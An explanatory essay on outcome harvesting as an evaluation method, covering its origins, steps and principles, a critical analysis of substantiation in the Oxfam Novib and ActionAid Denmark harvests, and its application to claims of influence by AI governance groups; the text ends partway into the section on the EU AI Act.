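# Outcome harvesting for tracing changes in AI safety norms, practices and policy

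## How outcome harvesting works

Outcome harvesting is an evaluation method for work whose results nobody could have listed in advance. The evaluator first collects evidence of what people and institutions now do differently, then asks whether a particular organisation helped bring about each change, and how. Independent people who know the events usually check some of the answers. Ricardo Wilson-Grau, an independent evaluator, developed the method with colleagues from 2002 onward, mainly for charities, campaign networks and the foundations that fund them. The usual short introduction is Wilson-Grau and Britt's *Outcome Harvesting* (2012), a guide for the Ford Foundation's Middle East and North Africa office, which they revised in 2013. They compare the method to forensic science because both start with what happened and work back to who contributed to it.

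People working on AI safety often face the conditions Wilson-Grau had in mind. Several groups press the same few companies and legislatures at once, the technology changes as they work, and an idea can appear in a company policy or a statute years after someone first wrote it down.

### Why a plan can be the wrong yardstick

Most evaluations of charities and public programmes check how many of its original targets a programme met. This works when staff know roughly which actions produce which effects, but it works badly for campaigning and policy work, where opponents respond, governments change, and sensible managers rewrite the plan as they go. In a passage that the evaluation theorist Michael Quinn Patton published after Wilson-Grau's death, Wilson-Grau described more than 40 projects and organisations whose managers had changed course so much that it made no sense to ask whether they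 had done what they first set out to do.

An evaluation based on a project's original plan can miss results the plan didn't anticipate. Suppose an institute wins a grant to persuade a parliament to require outside testing of AI models. The bill dies in committee, but an engineer at an AI company reads the institute's draft and copies its checklist into the company's release procedure. An evaluator working from the original plan would record a failure and have nowhere on the form to record the company's use of the checklist. If the campaign also provoked an industry group into lobbying for weaker rules, the evaluator would have nowhere to record that either.

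Outcome harvesting is not intended for projects that already rest on solid evidence or that closely follow a worked-out theory of how they will succeed, according to *Outcome harvesting*, an entry in BetterEvaluation's online library of evaluation methods. If an activity is already known to lead to a particular outcome, an evaluator can simply count that outcome.

### Where the method came from

Wilson-Grau took the definition of an outcome from Earl, Carden and Smutylo's *Outcome Mapping* (2001), a manual from the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public corporation that funds research in poorer countries. Aid donors at the time wanted proof of "impact", meaning lasting improvements in the lives of large numbers of people. Earl and colleagues thought this demand was self-defeating. To prove impact, an agency has to isolate the causes of a large change and claim one of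 them as its own, although such changes usually come from many actors over many years. They also pointed out the paradox that a successful programme's influence is low and still falling by the time the impact arrives. An outside programme has the most control at the beginning, when it sets the budget and picks its partners, and local people gradually take over if things go well.

Earl and colleagues responded by looking at changes in behaviour, which come one step earlier in the causal chain. For a project that installs water filters, an evaluator could count the filters and measure contaminants before and after. Earl and colleagues would rather know whether the people responsible for the water now monitor it, change the filters and call in an expert when they need one, because the water will not stay clean without this upkeep.

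Outcome Mapping is mainly a tool for planning and monitoring. A team names the partners it wants to influence and writes down, in advance, a graded set of changes it hopes to see in them. In outcome harvesting, Wilson-Grau kept the focus on behaviour but dropped the requirement to predict. Earl and colleagues considered only partners with whom a programme works directly, whereas Wilson-Grau and his colleagues also let a harvester record changes in people the programme has never met. For AI safety this second difference probably matters more than the first, since officials may use a technical paper without ever speaking to the people who wrote it.

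Outcome harvesting also derives from utilisation-focused evaluation, which Patton developed. Patton (2002), in *Utilization-Focused Evaluation (U-FE) Checklist*, starts from the premise that people should judge an evaluation by whether anyone uses it. The evaluator therefore identifies particular people who will act on the findings and designs the evaluation around the decisions they face. Patton recommends that, before collecting any data, the evaluator make up realistic findings and ask these users what they would do with them, while there is still time to change the design. The harvest user, a central figure in outcome harvesting, comes from this tradition.

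The method then grew through practice. The publisher's description in CommBox's *Outcome Harvesting* (2019), a catalogue record of Wilson-Grau's book, counts more than fifty evaluations, forty co-evaluators and almost 500 organisations. The United Nations Development Programme picked it in 2013 as one of eleven promising innovations in monitoring and evaluation, as an earlier version of BetterEvaluation's *Outcome harvesting* records, and ten teams at the World Bank Institute piloted a customised version. Wilson-Grau finished the book, *Outcome Harvesting* (2018), right before his death late that year, according to the biography on the method's own website, Outcome Harvesting's *Ricardo Wilson-Grau*. (The imprint gives 2019, so both dates are in circulation.)

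### Who takes part, and what counts as an outcome

An outcome is an observable change in the behaviour, relationships, actions, activities, policies or practices of a person, group or institution. The party that changed is the social actor. The person or organisation that influenced the change is the change agent, and in most harvests this is the body whose work is under evaluation. The harvester is the evaluator who runs the exercise, and may come from inside or outside the change agent's organisation. The harvest user needs the findings in order to decide something: a donor choosing what to fund next, say, or the change agent's own management. (In its current version, the BetterEvaluation entry uses "change agent" for somebody outside a project whom the project influences and who then influences others. Wilson-Grau and Britt's sense is the simpler one, and the one above.)

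The definition covers a wide range of actions. Wilson-Grau's book, in a passage quoted in BCcampus' textbook chapter *Outcome Harvesting*, gives examples from anti-corruption work: a minister publicly declares a limit on contracts awarded without competition, two rival parties cooperate on a transparency bill, and a government starts to publish its procurement records. An outsider could check whether each of these actions happened.

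Evaluators separate outcomes from three neighbouring things. The AI examples below are illustrations and do not come from a harvest.

| Level | Meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | What the change agent does | Researchers develop tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models |
| Output | A product of that work, within the change agent's control | The researchers publish a paper describing the tests |
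| Outcome | A change in what somebody else does | A company changes its release procedure to require the tests before launch |
| Impact | A lasting effect on people's well-being | Fewer accidents involving AI systems |

An outcome differs from an output in that someone else controls it. Researchers can decide whether to publish, for example, but not whether a company listens. The same event can therefore be an output or an outcome, depending on whose work the harvester is examining. When a company publishes a safety test for the first time, that is an output of the company but an outcome for a campaign group that spent two years asking for it.

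Because outcome harvesting stops short of measuring impact, a harvester can establish that a company adopted a testing rule without learning whether the rule prevents any harm. Earl and colleagues openly accepted this limitation, relying on reasoning to connect changed behaviour to eventual benefit rather than asking programmes to demonstrate the connection from data.

### The six steps

Wilson-Grau and Britt describe six steps, and they expect harvesters to move back and forth between them.

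First, the harvester and the harvest users design the harvest. They write a small number of questions whose answers the users could act on. In one example from the guide, the managers of a foundation's grant portfolio wanted to record eight years of results and improve their strategy. They asked what their grantees had collectively done to make global governance more democratic, and what that meant for the portfolio. Users and harvester also agree how long each description should be, which sources they will trust and how they will sort the results. In 2011, three evaluators managed to harvest 653 outcomes from 61 grantees of the UN Trust Fund to End Violence Against Women by describing each change in one or two sentences and each contribution in one or two more. This step produces a written design, which the users can revise later.

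The harvester then reads existing documents, such as progress reports, earlier evaluations and press releases, and drafts outcome statements from them. An outcome statement is a short record of who changed what, when and where, and how the change agent contributed; Wilson-Grau and Britt call it an outcome description. The harvester then writes questions about details missing from the drafts. According to one sample draft, a change agent's 2008 report on funding for women's rights inspired the creation of the Rita Fund in the United States. In the margin, the harvester asks who created the fund, when, and where exactly, and whether the change agent did anything more active than publish the report.

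In the third step, the harvester sends the drafts to the change agents, who correct them, fill the gaps, add outcomes that no document mentions and help to classify the whole set. Wilson-Grau and Britt warn that this takes several rounds, partly because people who are used to reporting what they did find it hard to report what others did. The harvester asks directly for negative and unintended results, and tells informants that readers will either disbelieve a spotless record or conclude that the organisation takes too few risks. Informants speak on the record. If publicity would endanger continuing work, the harvester can prepare a public version without the sensitive parts, but the full statement must still contain verifiable evidence. At the end of this step, the wording of the statements is final, but they are still only the change agents' account.

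In the next step, substantiation, the harvester shows a statement to someone who knows about the outcome and is independent of the change agent, and asks for an opinion on the record. The guide's sample form concerns the Association for Women's Rights in Development (AWID), an advocacy group, and an Iranian women's rights defender whom the guide calls M.B. Iranian authorities released M.B. in September 2011 after five months in prison. The form has one question about the description of the release and another about AWID's influence on it, and the substantiator can fully agree, partially agree or disagree with each. Keeping the questions separate is important because a person may know that a prisoner was released without knowing why.

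The substantiation step has weaknesses. Change agents may nominate their own substantiators, including allies who are independent in name only. The harvester may check only a sample of the statements, or none at all. Wilson-Grau wrote in a blog post for the American Evaluation Association that substantiation is unnecessary if the original data are credible enough for the intended use. Outcome Harvesting's *About OH*, a page on the method's practitioner-run website, likewise says that outside validation happens "if necessary". A report can therefore be called an outcome harvest even if no outsider has confirmed any of its findings.

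In the fifth step, analysis, the harvester sorts the statements and looks for patterns that answer the users' questions. One chart in the guide arranges 17 outcomes on women's inheritance rights in a single African country by year and by type: policy changes, practice changes, and earlier changes that helped produce either. Large harvests need a database; the UN Trust Fund analysis, for example, used about three dozen variables. The analysis produces a set of answers, each based on specific statements that a reader can look up.

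The last step is support for use. The harvester takes the findings to the users, proposes points for discussion and often runs the meeting. Wilson-Grau and Britt think harvesters should rarely recommend a course of action, since users also have to weigh political, legal and financial matters that a harvester knows little about. In their example, the managers of a national rights programme wanted to know which activities were cost-effective. The harvester had filed each outcome under one principal team, so the gender equity team, which existed largely to support the others, was credited with few. A manager who read only the totals might have cut it. Instead of recommending a decision, the harvester suggested that staff discuss how to judge a team with that role.

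Some practitioners now count five steps. *Outcome Harvesting & the Emerging Intersections with AI* (Scheers, 2026) combines the document review and the work with informants into one step called harvesting outcomes. Goele Scheers, who helped develop the method, also uses language models to find candidate outcomes in long documents and to sort finished statements. Capacity4dev, a European Union website for development staff, reported from the same webinar that she thinks software cannot replace the conversations with informants and substantiators.

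### The nine principles

Because each harvest differs, Wilson-Grau came to worry about whether evaluators were staying faithful to the method. In the passage that Patton published, he complained of finding as many misuses and abuses of it as creative advances. He responded by writing down the principles behind the steps, so that evaluators could change a step and still know what they had to preserve. The BetterEvaluation entry lists nine principles.

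Five of them govern the process:

- keep the harvest useful from start to finish;
- get the right people to participate, to the right degree;
- coach informants as they put outcomes into words;
- aim for fewer outcomes, because a smaller set is more useful;
- learn the method by doing it.

Four govern the content:

- harvest changes in social actors;
- word each outcome as a change that someone can observe or otherwise verify;
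- establish that the intervention plausibly influenced it;
- make the outcomes credible enough for their users.

Under the final principle, the harvest users decide what counts as "credible enough" for their own purposes. A foundation deciding whether to renew a small grant may reasonably accept thin evidence. Someone who later reads the same harvest to learn who shaped a law had no say in that standard and may need much more evidence.

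### One outcome statement, taken apart

In Wilson-Grau and Britt's example of an outcome statement, the Palestinian Authority revitalised an employment fund in 2009 for qualified people living in Palestine. The change agent was the Palestinian coalition of a campaign network, the Global Call to Action against Poverty.

The change has a social actor (the Palestinian Authority, acting through its Ministry of Labour), a year, a place and an action. The longer version adds that the ministry had at first resisted the proposal and was now working with civil society groups to rebuild and manage the Palestinian Fund for Employment and Social Protection. The earlier resistance is valuable detail because it lets a reader see how far the ministry's position moved. "Revitalises" is vague, since it could mean anything from a signed decree to a programme already paying for jobs, and according to the longer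 version the partners were still working out how to manage the fund. Someone checking the claim would want the month, the legal act and the sum of money.

The contribution took place over several years. In 2007 the Democratic Workers' Rights Centre, a labour organisation, presented a research report on the economic effects of unemployment. The coalition used the report to open talks with the government, which it combined with mass mobilisation. Its "Stand Up and Be Counted" campaign grew from 10,000 people at an event in 2006 to 1.2 million participants in 2008, over a quarter of the population. Supporting organisations then worked with the ministry to secure money from aid agencies and governments.

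The turnout figure is the most striking evidence, but it measures the campaign's activity, and a government can ignore a large crowd. The fundraising is better evidence because it involved working directly with the ministry on the fund, and donors' records could confirm it. The statement includes no official's explanation of why the ministry gave way, so a substantiator should ask about that first.

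The significance is the reason the outcome matters. Wilson-Grau and Britt present the fund in their example as a demonstration that mass citizen action, combined with engagement of political decision-makers, can transform government policy and practice. One case can illustrate this interpretation but hardly establish it, so a reader could fully accept the change and the contribution and still doubt the significance.

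Scheers gives a more precise example. In July 2018 Mongolia's Ministry of Labour and Social Protection brought 13 disabled people's organisations into a technical sub-working group to help draft one chapter of an employment law. The organisations had sent the ministry a lobby paper in May. In June a partner organisation met the ministry three times, lobbied for a meeting of the sub-working group, and gave it technical and logistical help. Somebody could check almost all of this by requesting records such as the paper, a list of members and the dates of the three meetings. The claim is also modest, because it covers who took part in drafting and not whether the finished law improved anyone's life.

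Wilson-Grau and Britt want a statement to be SMART, an acronym familiar from management, though they adapt the meaning of some of the letters. "Specific" and "measurable" mean that a reader without background knowledge can follow who changed what, and that the facts do not depend on who collects them. "Achieved" means that a logical link connects the change to what the change agent did. "Relevant" means that people placed to know judge the change to be a real step towards the change agent's goal. "Timely" means that the change fell within the period under review, although the contribution may be years older. They suggest that harvesters offer ranges to informants who cannot supply exact figures. An informant who does not know how many people demanded land may still know whether it was five to ten, about a hundred or nearly a thousand.

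In AI policy, the most common vague claim would be something like "companies now take safety more seriously", which nobody can check as it stands. A checkable claim would be "In March the company changed its release procedure so that an outside group tests each new model before launch". It specifies a company, a month and a rule, so an outsider could ask for the old and new procedures.

For the same reason, greater awareness does not count by itself. Wilson-Grau and Britt accept changes in awareness, knowledge or commitment as outcomes only when evidence shows an associated change in behaviour, relationships, actions, policies or practices. An official may sincerely say that a briefing on AI risk changed their thinking, yet never act differently. The briefing's organisers are also the people most likely to notice such praise. If the official later cites the briefing in a speech or inserts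 a clause into a bill, that action can be recorded.

Some practitioners now count changes in attitude as outcomes. The current BetterEvaluation entry includes attitudes and beliefs among the changes to harvest. *General OH Resources*, the Outcome Harvesting website's list of publications, includes a toolkit by Michelle Garred with Min Ma, revised in 2024, that adapts the method to cover changes of attitude. There is a case for this, since attitudes often shift before conduct does, and a harvest limited to conduct will miss the early changes. But including attitudes means relying more on what people say about themselves. The stricter 2012 rule therefore seems safer for work on AI companies and governments, both of which have reasons to profess concern.

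### Contribution, attribution and the standard of proof

Attribution means assigning a change, or a measured share of it, to one cause. Contribution is the weaker claim that the change agent played a plausible, checkable part, which may have been small, indirect or unintended. In the invented example of the institute whose checklist ended up in a company's release procedure, a harvester could show contribution by establishing that the engineer had the checklist and that its wording reappears in the procedure. Attribution would require knowing what the company would have done without the checklist, when a regulator, two competitors and a recent accident might all have given it reason to make the same change.

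Harvesters claim that an intervention contributed to a change, without estimating the size of the contribution or what would have happened otherwise. Wilson-Grau and Britt list "seeking attribution" among the common mistakes in a harvest, because a change agent is rarely the sole reason for a change. Earl and colleagues were equally firm that Outcome Mapping "never attempts attribution". The BCcampus chapter overstates the point by telling students that outcome harvesting does not try to assess causality at all. In his blog post, Wilson-Grau requires a plausible cause-and-effect contribution before anything counts as an outcome of an intervention, so a harvested statement is a causal claim. Two organisations can each claim to have contributed to the same law without contradiction, but their claims cannot be added up to give a total.

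The guide is inconsistent about how strong the evidence for that causal claim must be. In the chapter on design, Wilson-Grau and Britt write that the harvester establishes contribution "beyond a reasonable doubt", using validated reports, direct observation and inferences from either. Elsewhere they ask for "a plausible relationship of cause and effect", a plausible rationale, or evidence that is solid and plausible. The first standard comes from criminal trials, and to meet it a harvester would have to consider the other reasonable explanations and rule them out. Showing that an explanation is plausible doesn't do this, because rival explanations may be equally plausible.

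The procedure supports the lower standard, because its six steps do not require the harvester to test rival explanations, and including other actors' contributions in the outcome statement is optional. In the case of M.B., AWID convened the groups working for the release, organised conference calls and put the groups in direct contact with UN agencies. This contribution is believable, but proof beyond a reasonable doubt would have to come from inside the Iranian state, and the harvester will not get it from a form with three boxes to tick. Later accounts by Wilson-Grau and other practitioners speak of plausible influence, so "beyond a reasonable doubt" is best read as an aspiration that the method does not enforce.

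Readers of a harvest should treat each claimed contribution as only plausible unless the particular statement gives stronger evidence. A document that quotes the change agent's text is good evidence, and so is an account from the decision-maker who acted. A harvester who names the other likely causes and explains why they don't adequately account for the change has done more than the guide requires. Wilson-Grau and Britt sensibly advise that greater claims of change are likely to need greater evidence, but they let each harvest's users decide how much.

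### Limits that the guide admits

Wilson-Grau and Britt acknowledge several weaknesses, most of which arise from the harvester's decision to rely first on the change agents. The change agents are consulted first because they know most about what changed and how, but they also have a stake in the findings.

A harvest captures only the outcomes that informants know about, and this limits it most when influence spreads far from its source. Researchers whose idea spreads through conversations and other people's papers may never learn that a regulator adopted it, and the harvester who interviews them will not learn it either. If the people who did the work have left or decline to take part, much of the evidence is unavailable. Old outcomes take especially long to document.

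Outcome harvests tend to miss negative results because, as Wilson-Grau and Britt observe, change agents reporting on themselves are less likely to recall, track, document and report the harm they did. They ask harvesters to create a setting in which nobody suffers for being candid. That may be hard when the harvest user is a donor about to decide on the next grant.

Persuading a government not to pass a bad law, or a company not to release a model, can be a significant outcome, but Wilson-Grau and Britt concede that it is awkward to describe as a change. Evidence for it is inherently limited, since the main observable fact is that nothing happened.

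A harvest is not expected to be exhaustive, so the number of outcomes is not a reliable measure of influence. An organisation with forty outcomes may have had more influence than one with ten, or it may have kept better records, employed more talkative staff or split each change into several statements.

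## Checking the claims in the Oxfam Novib and ActionAid Denmark harvests

In two published harvests, evaluators checked an organisation's claims with outsiders. One covers Oxfam Novib's Global Programme, which spent €22 million supporting 38 organisations between 2005 and 2008. The other covers ActionAid Denmark's Tax Justice Programme. In both, few of the outsiders who replied contradicted the claims. It is less clear how strongly this supports the claims, because the organisations under evaluation had nominated the outsiders.

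Most of the figures come from Causal Map (2026), a working paper on outcome harvesting by a company that makes software for evaluators. They need some care because the paper is a second-hand account, and the company read the evaluation reports mainly to find the questions that clients had asked. The paper also contains at least one error, giving the total of four, three and six questions for three harvests as nine instead of 13. Its substantiation figures for Oxfam Novib do add up.

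### How the Oxfam Novib grantees chose and worded their outcomes

Oxfam Novib, the Dutch member of the Oxfam confederation, had a Global Programme that funded groups working on sustainable livelihoods and on social and political participation. Ricardo Wilson-Grau, Juliette Majot and Wolfgang Richert evaluated the programme in 2010, according to *Evaluation reports*, the Outcome Harvesting website's list of public harvests.

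Oxfam Novib asked the evaluators how far the grantees had achieved outcomes and contributed to changes in policy and practice. It also wanted to know whether the programme had responded well to a changing world, whether the grantees had added value to Oxfam's campaigns, and how the programme had helped the grantees get their results. The evaluators rewrote one sub-question because its original wording implied comparing planned and actual outcomes, which they had already agreed not to do.

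The harvest drew its outcomes from the ten that each grantee considered most significant. The evaluators exchanged drafts with each grantee, usually for two or three rounds, until both sides agreed on the wording. Wilson-Grau and Britt report in their guide that Oxfam Novib wanted several paragraphs on each outcome and that the final document ran to 400 pages.

This is a sensible way to learn what a programme's successes looked like, but it can't show how often the grantees succeeded, because each chose from its best results.

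The harvest also involved two levels of contribution. A grantee might have influenced a ministry, and Oxfam Novib's money might have helped the grantee do so. An official at the ministry could confirm the grantee's influence without knowing who funded the work. Such confirmation is therefore weak evidence of Oxfam Novib's own influence, which Oxfam Novib had also asked about.

### How many outcomes the Oxfam Novib harvest contained

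Published accounts disagree about the total number of outcomes. Wilson-Grau and Britt give "nearly 200 outcomes" from 30 grantees. The list on the Outcome Harvesting website gives more than 300 outcomes from 111 countries. The BetterEvaluation entry also gives more than 300, but its wording is almost the same as the website's, so it probably isn't a separate confirmation.

According to Causal Map, the evaluators tried to substantiate every other outcome, 112 in all, which implies a total of about 224 if taken literally. A total of 300 would have meant 150 attempts, so the higher figure is hard to reconcile with the 112 reported. The guide's figure is closer to 224, and the gap would narrow further if that figure left out a few outcomes from the other eight grantees. The guide is imprecise about details, though. Wilson-Grau and Britt call this a five-year harvest, while the evaluation's title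 covers 2005 to 2008.

A total slightly above 200 therefore seems most likely, but the conflict between the figures is unresolved. The total matters because substantiators replied about only 66 outcomes, which is about a third of the harvest if the total was 200 and about a fifth if it was 300. Whichever total is right, most of the 400-page document relies on the grantees' accounts and the evaluators' questioning of them.

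### What the substantiators said about Oxfam Novib's grantees

The evaluators tried to check 112 outcomes and received replies from 95 people, covering 66 of the outcomes. Causal Map reports the results as counts, from which the percentages are calculated.

| Result | Outcomes | Share of the 66 answered | Share of the 112 attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 30 | 45% | 27% |
| Partly supported | 21 | 32% | 19% |
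| Mixed | 12 | 18% | 11% |
| Disputed | 3 | 5% | 3% |
| No reply | 46 | – | 41% |

"Mixed" probably means that substantiators gave different answers about the same outcome, for example if one agreed fully and another partly. There were more substantiators than outcomes, so at least some outcomes had more than one.

Choosing every other outcome to check was a good decision. If the evaluators simply went down the list, neither they nor the grantees could select the strongest claims, and the outcomes they skipped should resemble the ones they checked.

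The non-replies undo much of this advantage. The evaluators failed to reach anybody for 46 of the 112 outcomes. Substantiators fully supported 45% of the outcomes they answered about, which is 27% of the outcomes the evaluators tried to check. A summary could truthfully report either figure, but the lower one better describes how much of the checking succeeded. It doesn't measure accuracy, because an unanswered email is not evidence that a claim is false.

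The disputed share of the 112 outcomes would be 3% (3 outcomes) if every missing substantiator had accepted the claim at least in part, and 44% (49 outcomes) if all of them had disagreed. By the same reasoning, between 27% and 68% of the outcomes could be fully supported.

Neither extreme is plausible. People change jobs and abandon email addresses for reasons unrelated to whether a campaign group has exaggerated, so the missing answers might closely resemble those received. But someone who disagrees with a friendly organisation may prefer not to reply, and changes that few people noticed may be harder to substantiate and more likely to be overstated. If the missing substantiators would have disagreed five times as often as those who answered, about 12% of the claims would be disputed.

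The evaluators got less than full agreement on 36 of the 66 answered outcomes, or 55%. A substantiator can agree only partly because the description omits another group's work, gets a date wrong, or greatly overstates the grantee's role. Only the last of these seriously damages a claim of influence, but the totals don't separate them. The totals also don't separate doubts about whether the change happened from doubts about who caused it.

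### The percentages in the ActionAid Denmark harvest

Goele Scheers evaluated ActionAid Denmark's Tax Justice Programme, which aimed to improve public services for people living in poverty and to secure fairer redistribution through taxation. Unusually, the change agents in her harvest rated their own contribution to each outcome as a percentage. Scheers recorded this rating alongside the outcome's year, country, social actor and significance.

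According to Causal Map, most of the ratings were above 60%, with nineteen outcomes at 80% and three at 90%. Scheers lowered some of them where the documentary evidence was thin. Substantiators then gave their own percentages for eighteen outcomes. In three cases the substantiator's figure was lower than the change agent's, and the largest gap was between 90% and 50%.

For fifteen of the eighteen outcomes, the substantiator gave at least as much credit as the change agent had claimed. This is only limited support for the claims, because the sample is small and the change agents nominated the substantiators. Even if Scheers had drawn the eighteen at random, three lower ratings would be compatible with a true rate of lower ratings anywhere from about 4% to 41% (95% confidence interval).

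A more basic problem is that it isn't clear what the percentages measure. An organisation that gives itself 80% for a new tax law might mean that it did 80% of the campaigning, that the law would have been 80% less likely to pass without its work, or just that its role was very important. A substantiator could give the same number but mean something different by it, and the two would appear to agree.

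Ratings of this kind don't have to add up to 100% either. Suppose three organisations campaign for the same law, which would have failed if any one of them had not taken part. Each could honestly claim 100%, in the sense that its work was indispensable, for a total of 300%. A funder that treated each percentage as a share of the credit would count the law three times.

Practitioners of outcome harvesting usually claim contribution and refuse to measure attribution, but ActionAid's percentage ratings show that an evaluator can set this convention aside. None of the client questions that Causal Map collected from three harvests was about the share of a change due to the funder. The percentages may still be useful for ranking outcomes. If staff rate one outcome at 90% and another at 40%, they probably believe they mattered more to the first, but it would be a mistake to use the 90% to calculate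 cost-effectiveness.

### Counts with no known total behind them

A harvester searches for outcomes until the informants, time or money runs out. Nobody knows how many outcomes there were to find, so the number harvested can't be converted into a proportion of the total. The Oxfam Novib evaluators warned that their set of outcomes was not exhaustive and advised caution in comparing the numbers.

The selection rule had each of the 38 grantees choose from its ten most significant outcomes, so the harvest could not exceed 380, however much the grantees had achieved. A grantee with fifty good results would have looked the same as one with ten.

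Other harvests on the Outcome Harvesting website have very different counts. Evaluators of a US$54 million Ford Foundation human rights initiative documented 1,250 outcomes from 13 organisations, or about 96 each, while Oxfam Novib's grantees averaged between five and eight, depending on which total is right. This more than tenfold difference probably has more to do with what the evaluators asked for than with how much influence the organisations had.

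An evaluation of the Global Network of Civil Society Organisations for Disaster Reduction shows how much the standard for inclusion matters. Kornelia Rassmann and Richard Smith recorded 180 changes that participants believed had happened, but these were too vague to count as outcomes under the method's rules. They had 21 outcomes that met the rules, and chose six themes from those to develop into longer stories for more independent sources to check. Someone could accurately quote either figure, depending on whether they wanted to promote the network's work or question it.

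Scheers tried to address missing outcomes in the ActionAid harvest by asking the participants to look for gaps. At the end of the harvesting workshop, they reviewed the whole set and named areas of change that seemed absent or under-represented, then added outcomes in those areas over the following week. This correction is useful and takes little effort, since people who worked on a programme will often notice if nobody has mentioned local government, for example. But they can't add outcomes they never heard about, and asking them to fill gaps gives them a reason to find something for every area, including areas where little happened.

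Scheers reported two further biases in the counts. The first is that most of the outcomes were recent. People remember last year better than the year before it, so a chart of such outcomes by year will tend to rise towards the present even if the programme's influence was constant. The second is that a first harvest tends to bring in the large changes, so only 6% of the outcomes were rated minor. That figure reflects what participants thought worth reporting, and does not show that 94% of the programme's effects were substantial.

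### Whether nominated substantiators are a real check

The main objection to both sets of results is that a change agent will nominate people who are likely to agree. This can happen without any dishonesty, because an organisation knows its allies best, has their current email addresses, and can expect them to answer. Those allies may also have learned about the organisation's role from the organisation itself, in which case their agreement isn't independent evidence.

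A substantiator's agreement is weaker evidence the more often that person would also agree with false claims. In an invented example, half of 200 claims of influence are true, and a nominated substantiator agrees with 95% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. The substantiator therefore supports 175 claims, of which 95 are true and 80 are false. For a reader, this agreement raises the probability that a claim is true only from 50% to 54%.

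Now suppose an independent checker agrees with 85% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. This checker wrongly rejects more true claims than the nominee does, perhaps because they know less about the work. But the checker supports only 115 claims, and 85 of them (74%) are true.

| Substantiator (invented rates) | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Chance the claim is true after agreement | Chance it is true after disagreement |
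|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominee | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Independent and informed | 85% | 30% | 74% | 18% |
| Independent but uninformed | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

A checker's agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the checker's rate of agreement with true claims divided by their rate of agreement with false ones. The multiplier is about 1.19 for the nominee and 2.83 for the informed independent checker, so roughly six agreeing nominees would provide as much evidence as one agreeing independent checker. This assumes that the six reached their opinions separately, which would not be true of allies who attended the same briefing.

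Nomination looks better in the last column. Nominees are expected to agree, so when one disagrees, the chance that the claim is true falls to 20% on these numbers, almost as low as if the independent checker had disagreed. The disputed outcomes in the Oxfam Novib harvest therefore deserve close attention even though there are only three, and so does the ActionAid outcome on which a nominee gave 50% where the change agent had claimed 90%.

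Nomination is useful because change agents often know who was present when a decision was made. Someone with no connection to the change agent may have no idea who influenced the decision, and the bottom row shows that an uninformed outsider's opinion does not change the odds. An informed ally is more useful than such an outsider, so replacing nominees with whoever happens to be neutral would not necessarily improve a harvest.

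Oxfam Novib's results are consistent with substantiators who could tell true claims from false ones and with substantiators who would agree with almost anything. If 100 claims are all true and substantiators agree with 95% of true claims, the evaluators will record 95 agreements. They will also record 95 if half the claims are false but substantiators agree with 95% of whatever they are shown. Causal Map makes the same point about Oxfam Novib's three disagreements, which could mean either that the descriptions were accurate or that this kind of substantiation rarely overturns anything. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how often substantiators chosen by somebody else disagree, and the Oxfam Novib evaluators did not collect that figure.

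Half of the answered outcomes, 33 of 66, received partial or mixed support, which is some evidence that the nominees were not simply choosing the most favourable answer. But an ally who thinks a claim is wrong can tick "partially agree" to avoid an awkward conversation. Wilson-Grau and Britt point out that a substantiator sometimes disagrees with a description that is accurate but incomplete, and they recommend reading the comments before deciding whether to discount an outcome. A reader who sees only the totals can't tell how many of the partial agreements came from people who thought the claim was wrong.

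Harvests do sometimes produce unwelcome findings. CARE, an aid organisation, harvested 46 outcomes in an internal evaluation of a project with garment workers in Bangladesh. Some were negative. According to the BetterEvaluation entry, the project had encouraged workers to make demands of their employers, which put the workers at considerable risk. The evaluators had held workshops with workers, organisers and trade union officials. This probably helped bring the negative outcomes to light, since workers facing retaliation have less reason than project staff to leave it out.

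### The reply that credibility depends on use

Defenders of the method can answer this objection by saying that a harvest only has to be as credible as its intended users require. Wilson-Grau and Britt also allow donors or strategic allies to choose the substantiators, or an outside panel of experts to judge groups of outcomes. Having the change agent nominate substantiators is therefore one option, and users who need a tougher check can pay for one.

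The standard a harvest should meet depends on the decision it will inform. If a programme manager is choosing three campaigns to discuss at a staff meeting, the nominee's 54% is good enough, because an exaggerated claim would waste only an hour of conversation. A foundation about to commit several million euros because a group says it changed a law might reasonably want 70% or more. In the invented example, only the independent checker's agreement would meet that threshold.

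But the intended use determines only how strong the evidence needs to be, not whether the claim is true or how much a friendly witness adds to the evidence. Users can also trust a harvest too much. If the foundation knows only that an independent person "fully substantiated" the claim, it may treat the nominee's agreement as though it were worth 74%. The defence works only when users know who chose the substantiators and how many failed to reply. It is also weak for later readers of a public report, who don't know the grantees as Oxfam Novib's managers did.

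Reviewers can also assess finished evaluations using the quality criteria and coding form annexed to IOB's *The effectiveness of support to lobby and advocacy* (2023), a synthesis of evidence from Dutch foreign ministry programmes. Such criteria can help reviewers notice when an evaluator hasn't explained how a sample was drawn. The criteria are a weaker test of whether the substantiators were right, because a well-documented harvest can still rely on the word of friends. To test reliability directly, an evaluator could send the same outcome statements to two groups of informed people, one chosen by the change agent and one by somebody else, and compare their answers.

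## How European AI campaigners reported their influence on the AI Act

No AI safety or AI governance organisation appears to have published an outcome harvest of its work, though one may exist under another name or in a foundation's private files. These organisations mostly publish annual reviews written by their own staff. There is a fuller source on European AI policy, a 2023 report in which a funder collected claims of influence from 16 groups, many of which had campaigned over the EU's AI Act. The report isn't an outcome harvest either, but there is enough public evidence about one of its claims, on facial recognition in public places, to show what a harvester would do with it.

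### How AI governance groups document their influence

Convergence Analysis, a nine-person think tank, published a fairly typical review in March 2025. Staff counted 20 articles and 184,000 TikTok views, which are outputs. They also claimed that their advice "directly informed" a proposed US rule on reporting by AI developers, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI had incorporated some of their language. An outsider could check the claim about the code by comparing the two texts, but the review quotes neither. The claim about the US rule is harder to check. Elsewhere, staff write that they consulted "on" the proposed rule, and if they commented only after officials had proposed it, they can't have shaped the proposal. To their credit, they also report that a plan for a registry of AI chips reached a congressional committee and stalled.

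Future Matters, a Berlin think tank, found that 13 of 22 major donors couldn't say whether AI governance work achieves anything. Some advisers to large donors think this is partly the donors' fault, because they estimate a grant's effects before paying and rarely check afterwards. These advisers want funder and grantee to agree on a handful of indicators in writing before the grant is paid. The grantee would estimate its probability of success on each, and both sides would score them once a year, including the failures. A fundraiser who has promised a new law may become more modest when asked for a percentage. A group that gives itself a 95% chance on every target has probably chosen easy ones.

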